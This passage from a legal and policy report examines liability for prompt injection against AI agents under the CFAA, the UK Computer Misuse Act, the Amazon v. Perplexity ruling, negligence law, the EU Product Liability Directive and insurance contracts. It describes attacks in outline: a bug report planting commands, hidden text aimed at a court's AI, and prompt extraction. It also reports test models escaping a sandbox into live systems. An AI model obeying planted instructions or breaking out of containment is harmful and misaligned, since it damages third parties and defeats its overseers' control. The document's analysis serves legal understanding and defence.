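Many of the best results come only from the people who built the defence, including those for ResGate, ToolFence, SARA, Prudentia, SPILLWAY and the approval check in the network tests. ROPE did well in *AutoDojo*, but some of the same people worked on both, and the makers of a rival system got some attacks past ROPE. Li and colleagues tested DRIFT and PIGuard, which they had helped to build, though PIGuard's poor score suggests that they did not design the test to favour their own work.

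Several outside teams have tested CaMeL and Progent, and the results vary widely. Progent lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points in the *AutoDojo* tests, but by 47 points with GPT-4o on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues attribute the larger drop to AgentDyn's long tasks and larger sets of tools, where small errors in the rules accumulate until the rules allow almost nothing useful.

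## Who is answerable in law

Whoever planted the text is the obvious person to hold responsible, but victims often can't find them, as the Cline incident showed. A victim may then try to recover the loss from whoever made, deployed or used the agent. Courts have decided very little about this, so most answers are lawyers' arguments about how older statutes would apply.

### The attacker: access and authorisation

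The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main computer crime statute in the United States, dates from the 1980s and allows both criminal charges and civil suits. Four of its offences, as they appear in the U.S. Code (2015), could cover planted text.

| CFAA offence | What a prosecutor must prove | Main difficulty with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional access to a computer, without authorisation or beyond it, that yields information | The attacker may never connect to the victim's computer |
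| Fraud | Knowing access of the same kind, with intent to defraud, that furthers the fraud and yields something of value | The same, and small amounts of computing time don't count |
| Damage by transmission | Knowingly sending a program, information, code or command, and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation | The attacker may want to use the computer, not harm it |
| Damage by access | Intentional access without authorisation that causes damage | The attacker may never connect to the victim's computer |

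Suppose a stranger files a bug report containing planted instructions, and a company's agent reads it and runs the stranger's program on the company's server. Khanna, an undergraduate, argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an essay in the Cornell Policy Review, that the statute doesn't cover this. In Khanna's account, the stranger only wrote text where anyone may write. The agent had permission to use the server, and software can't form the intent that the offence requires.

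The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives this argument some support. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a wrong purpose. It described the question as whether the gates to part of a system are up or down for a particular person. In Khanna's view, the agent entered only parts of the system that were open to it, and the attacker did not enter the system at all.

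In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Lawfare, 2024), the law professor Ido Kilovaty argues that prompt injection can be a crime because anyone who deliberately gets round a restriction written in code has gained access without authorisation. He compares it to SQL injection, which lawyers already regard as illegal. But he was writing about people who trick a chatbot into producing forbidden material, not about text that a stranger leaves for someone else's agent. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, consider both situations and find "a reasonable case" that both violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), though they concede that a court could read the statute more narrowly.

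Kilovaty's comparison has a weakness. If David C is right that a language model has no boundary between instructions and data, it is hard to say which barrier inside the model the attacker got past. But a prosecutor may not need to identify one. The attacker had no account on the company's server and could not have logged in to run a program there. The server's access controls kept the attacker out, even though they let the agent in. Khanna's gap appears only if a court examines the agent's permission instead of the attacker's.

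Two older rules suggest that a court would examine the attacker's intent. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The court noted that he had exploited an email program and a directory service in ways unrelated to their intended function. Using a bug tracker to run a stranger's program is likewise unrelated to its function, which is to collect reports. A general federal rule also makes it a crime to wilfully cause an act that would be a crime to do oneself. The relevant intent under that rule is the attacker's, which answers Khanna's point about the agent, but the rule applies only to criminal charges.

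The case is much weaker against someone who simply asks. In ResourceHijackBench, strangers asked agents to train models or call paid services, and the agents usually agreed. If a deployer lets the public talk to an agent that can use the deployer's GPUs, a defendant can argue that access was open and that, as in *Van Buren*, the only fault was a bad purpose.

### Damage, fraud and stolen computing

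The offence of damage by transmission doesn't depend on access, so it avoids most of this argument. Khanna doubts that ordinary English counts as a "program, information, code, or command". That doubt seems unfounded, because planted text is at least information. Khanna's other doubt is more serious, because the text causes harm only through the agent's own choices.

A prosecutor would also have to prove that the attacker meant to cause damage, which the CFAA defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An unwanted program arguably impairs a system's integrity, and a cryptocurrency miner that occupies a GPU makes it unavailable to its owner. The LeechHijack attack fits this definition less easily because it barely slowed the agent and let the user's work continue.

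The maximum sentence for a first offence of this kind rises from one year to ten if the loss reaches 5,000 dollars in a year or the damage affects ten or more computers. An altered software release could damage that many computers within minutes.

The fraud offence does not apply if the offender sought and obtained only the use of a computer, and that use was worth no more than 5,000 dollars in any one-year period. Someone who used a hijacked agent to take 600,000 dollars' worth of model calls would be far above the limit. A tool that took 3 dollars' worth from each of 10,000 users would be a harder case, because the 30,000-dollar total exceeds the limit but each user's loss does not.

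The clause refers to "the computer" in the singular and has no rule for adding victims together, although Congress included one elsewhere in the statute. A defendant would therefore argue that each small theft is exempt. A prosecutor could reply that all the calls ran on one model provider's machines, or that the offender obtained more than use of a computer, such as cryptocurrency or a trained model.

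Prosecutors can also use other laws, such as the wire fraud statute, which doesn't require unauthorised access to a computer. Charles Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud after mining cryptocurrency on cloud machines he never paid for. But he had lied to the cloud companies' staff, and it is less certain that lying to an AI agent would count as wire fraud.

A victim who wants to sue under the CFAA usually has to show a loss of at least 5,000 dollars within a year. The definition of loss plainly includes the cost of investigating an offence and restoring a system, but less clearly includes a computing bill. Albert and colleagues note that in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court tied loss to the kind of technological harm that hacking causes. If a hijacked agent runs up 4,000 dollars in computing charges and the victim spends 1,500 dollars investigating, the victim meets the threshold only if the charges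 count as loss.

The same uncertainty affects security researchers, whose harmless test code has run on real companies' agents. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith research under the CFAA. Albert and colleagues point out that the department could reverse this policy at any time, and that the policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

Judges have punished prompt injection in litigation. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,000 reais (about 16,500 dollars) for hiding white text in a petition that told an AI tool to contest the petition only superficially, according to Bush and Gray in *Prompt Injection Hacking*. The court's own AI system detected and blocked the text, but the court held that the lawyers had breached their duty as soon as they inserted it. In August a Connecticut judge issued what appears to be the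 first American sanction for an attack of this kind on a court, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). Both rulings rest on duties of honesty towards a court, which a stranger who plants instructions in a bug report doesn't owe.

The closest American lawsuit between companies is on hold for mediation and may never produce a ruling. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical information service, accused its competitor Doximity of using prompts to extract OpenEvidence's confidential instructions. OpenEvidence later dropped its trade secret claim in favour of claims about unauthorised access and unfair business conduct.

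### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

The wording of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits planted text better. A person commits its basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. They don't have to connect to the computer themselves. A person commits a second offence by doing an act they know is unauthorised, if they intend to impair a computer or are reckless about impairing it. The Act treats causing such an act as doing it.

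In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), about a teenager who had flooded a former employer with emails, the High Court held that the owner of an email server consents to ordinary messages but not to messages meant to disrupt it. The court thereby rejected an argument similar to one a defendant might make about AI agents, that a company whose agent reads public bug reports has consented to whatever they contain. The Fraud Act 2006 also covers false statements to a machine, so it could apply to someone who lied to an agent to get free computing.

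### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on agents and computer crime is Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity, which does not involve hijacking. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome in Amazon's store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to have the agent identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian statute.

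On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, against Perplexity. The order barred Perplexity's agents from customers' password-protected accounts and required the company to delete data it had collected there, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*. The judge found that Amazon would probably win, because customers could not authorise access that Amazon had forbidden. She relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that had kept using Facebook with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. Law360 reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later.

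On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help, and that Perplexity had not, because only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The agent takes screenshots of that browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal charges as accomplices.

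On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw (2026) reports. On 10 September, the court turned down Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and the case continues before the trial judge. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost 5,000 dollars. According to HaystackID, the court also did not consider the CFAA's fraud offence, because Amazon had not pressed that point on appeal. The judges expressly left open tort claims, which are civil claims for wrongs such as negligence, and said that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service against users.

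Claims outside the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) can be expensive for a defendant. The data company hiQ won an appeal under the CFAA over its copying of public LinkedIn profiles, but the trial judge later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

### What the ruling leaves open for a hijacked agent

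Comet's agent did what its users asked. Suppose instead that planted text in a product review leads a shopping agent to break into another customer's account. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the user accessed the store's computers, using the agent as a tool. But the user did not intend the break-in and so would lack the intent that the CFAA requires. Neither the maker's servers nor the attacker contacted the store. A court might find that nobody both accessed the account and intended to do so, unless it treats the attacker as the person using the tool.

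The lawyer Zefang Wu argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026) that courts should ask whose task the agent was carrying out. An agent doing its user's task would share the user's right of access. If the agent's maker used the session for its own purposes, the maker would need its own authorisation. Wu doesn't discuss hijacking, but an agent that obeys planted text is carrying out the attacker's task, so the same test would make the attacker answerable for the access. The principle is sensible and close to the existing federal rule about causing a crime through someone else.

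Makers may have less protection than the ruling suggests. Many agents, including the cloud versions of Codex and Claude Code, now run on their maker's servers and contact other websites from there. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that if a company contacts a website directly in this way, or controls the agent more closely, the company itself could count as having accessed the site. Wu objects that where a program runs is a poor basis for deciding who committed a crime. Moving a task from a laptop to the cloud does not change its purpose.

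Commentators disagree about how far the ruling should reach. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed it as protection for people who build tools for others. In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman was less sure how the ruling affects users. He also recalled that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets, even though, as he understood the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves.

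### Intent after the July 2026 incidents

At the Perplexity hearing, one judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report on Stockopedia. The question became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. No one had told the models to attack those companies, so lawyers looked for intent among the people who ran the tests.

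*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company could be liable under the CFAA for recklessly causing damage if it switched off a model's safeguards and left the model with some connection to the outside world. It cites the *Morris* case and a 2021 ruling that let a suit go ahead against Porsche over a remote update that allegedly damaged cars.

Their theory has a gap because the offence requires intentional access without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. Morris released his program so that it would enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars. OpenAI, however, had tried to keep its models inside a sandbox, and carelessness in doing so would not show that it intended the access.

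The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations. If a user tells an agent to break into a system, the agent is the user's instrument. If a user gives a vague goal to an agent known to be good at hacking, the question is whether the break-in was foreseeable enough for a court to infer knowledge. If the agent does something nobody could reasonably have expected, intent is very hard to prove. Axios describes an Australian case that seems to fit the second situation. A user asked an agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

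A deployer whose agent obeys planted text would usually be in the third situation, because the deployer did not choose the target and may not know that the attack happened. The main exception is wilful blindness, a doctrine under which deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing it. Knowing in general that prompt injection exists should not be enough. A deployer who received repeated alerts that its agent was entering other companies' systems, and stopped reading them, would be much more likely to be found wilfully blind.

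Prosecution has become more likely, although the offences have not changed. In June 2026 an executive order directed the Justice Department to prioritise CFAA cases involving AI. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

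Victims cannot sue under the CFAA for negligent software design, so a victim who blames the agent's maker needs another legal basis. The usual one is negligence, which requires proof that the defendant owed the victim a duty, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios he thinks American courts are unlikely to make AI companies pay even when they took reasonable care, at least if judges see AI as socially useful.

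Khanna proposes a duty on deployers to protect against indirect prompt injection, and points out that the Federal Trade Commission has treated protection against SQL injection as a company's responsibility since its 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess. Prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, has no reliable remedy, so a court could reasonably expect a deployer to limit what a hijacked agent can do, but not to prevent every injection.

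An American judge, Learned Hand, offered a formula for reasonable care in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when its burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B<P\,L$$

Suppose that removing an agent's command line would cost a company 1,000 dollars a year in lost convenience, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hijacking that would cost the company 50,000 dollars and its customers 5 million. The company's own expected loss is only 50 dollars a year, so it has no selfish reason to remove the command line. But the expected loss to everyone is 5,050 dollars, more than the precaution would cost, so Hand's formula would make the omission negligent. In real cases nobody knows the probability $P$, but the formula shows why a company may still owe others a precaution that it could rationally skip for its own sake.

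A negligence claim over a computing bill may also fail because American and English courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss, where nobody has suffered injury or property damage. There are exceptions, especially where the parties had a special relationship. But someone who has no contract with the agent's maker or deployer may be unable to recover the bill, even if the company was careless.

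California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Alston & Bird sees the law as part of a wider reluctance among legislators to let companies avoid responsibility by blaming an AI agent as if it were an independent person.

The statute doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The victim still has to prove the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to someone else's fault. After a hijacking, a deployer could therefore argue that a criminal caused the harm, but not that the agent acted on its own. The success of that argument would depend largely on how foreseeable the attack was, and few deployers could call it unforeseeable given how much companies have published about prompt injection.

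Fault may be easier to prove than the technology suggests. Anat Lior, another law professor quoted by Axios, observes that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's software. A court might draw a similar inference when an agent installs a program because of an instruction in a stranger's bug report, if the deployer kept a log.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

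The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further than negligence law because a victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but courts can presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to bring claims over defective commercial AI software.

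Several of its rules are well suited to cases involving hijacked agents. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the safety-related cybersecurity requirements that apply to it. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the victim by contract, and that liability isn't reduced if a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the damage. A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but this would be hard to use for prompt injection, which researchers have described publicly since 2022.

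The difficulty is the kind of damage that counts.

| Loss after a hijacking | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's own property | Yes, unless the person uses it only for work |
| Destroyed private data, such as family photographs | Yes |
| Destroyed business data | No |
| A company's lost income | No |
| A computing bill, private or business | No, if the bill is the only loss |

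Only individuals can claim for their own losses under the directive, and it does not cover purely financial loss. The Brazilian tyre shop with the 7,500-dollar Google charge would therefore have had no claim under the directive, even if it had been in Europe and a hijacked agent had caused the charge. A family might have a claim if its agent followed planted text and deleted its photographs.

Businesses have to rely on contracts and on each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

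### Contracts, refunds and insurance

When a contract exists, it usually matters more than any of these rules. Software companies commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as missed profits. A customer who pays 20 dollars a month could recover at most 240 dollars, however large the loss the hijacked agent caused. Free software licences usually exclude liability altogether. Courts can strike down some of these terms, especially in contracts with consumers, but they normally enforce them between businesses.

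A limit on the supplier's liability doesn't determine whether the customer owes the bill. Cloud contracts generally make customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including use by intruders, unless the provider's breach of contract caused it. The owner of a hijacked agent has a weaker argument against paying than the victim of a stolen key, because the owner's own software made the calls.

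American federal law recognises electronic contracts made through automated agents, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A customer whose agent followed planted text could argue that the action was not attributable to them. The provider would reply that it received a valid key and had every reason to think the customer approved. The provider's argument is probably stronger, since it could not see what the agent had read.

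Many of these disputes end in a request for a refund. Cloud providers sometimes cancel charges after a break-in, usually case by case and after the customer has secured the account. Customers have no right to this goodwill, so two with the same loss may get different answers. A customer who can show when the misuse began and how quickly it stopped has a better chance of persuading the provider.

A company may not be able to rely on insurance instead. Bush and Gray report that insurers have begun to ask about AI in renewal questionnaires, and may exclude AI incidents when a company has no documented risk assessment. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mostly cover injury and damage to other people's property, so a company worried about a computing bill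 has to check its cyber and crime policies.

Older disputes over deceived employees show that coverage can depend on the wording of the insurance policy. In 2018 a federal appeals court ordered an insurer to cover 4.8 million dollars that the software company Medidata had wired to fraudsters after receiving emails with forged senders. In 2016 another appeals court refused cover to the oil company Apache because the fraudulent email was only incidental to payments its staff had chosen to make. An insurer could similarly argue that a hijacked agent made an authorised payment for a bad reason. A company that relies on agents should ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers such payments.

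### The maker, the deployer or the user

The case for holding the maker liable is that only the maker can retrain the model, most people keep the default settings it chooses, and it can spread the cost of rare losses across all its customers. Lior thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. One reason is that a maker that advertises strong protection influences how much its customers rely on it, as Anthropic's dispute with Rehberger illustrates.

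A model's maker often doesn't know which tools a deployer has connected, or who can write to the agent. If makers had to pay for every hijacking, careful deployers would help cover careless deployers' losses through higher prices. The problem is worse with open models, because their makers can't monitor or update the copies that other people run.

The deployer decides what the agent can reach, which usually determines how much damage an injection can do. The deployer is therefore the strongest candidate for liability when it gave an agent far more power than the job required, as Cline did. The argument is weaker for a small business that kept the recommended settings and could not test them, and the maker should then bear more of the loss.

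Users could be held liable because they benefit from the agent and choose which accounts to connect, much as employers answer for many of their employees' mistakes at work. But making users pay would prevent few attacks, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment missed even a plainly dangerous command. It would be fairer to make users pay if they asked for something unlawful, switched off a protection or ignored a specific warning.

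The company that sells the metered service is a fourth candidate when the harm is a computing bill. It can see unusual consumption as it happens and refuse further calls. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to 50 dollars, which gives card companies a strong reason to detect fraud. A similar rule for cloud computing would give providers a reason to offer spending caps that work immediately.

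Providers could fairly object that some customers would run expensive jobs and then blame a hijacked agent. The customer's claim is hard to disprove when every call came from their usual machine. Providers could limit that risk by letting each customer set a firm cap on charges and covering only the amount above it.
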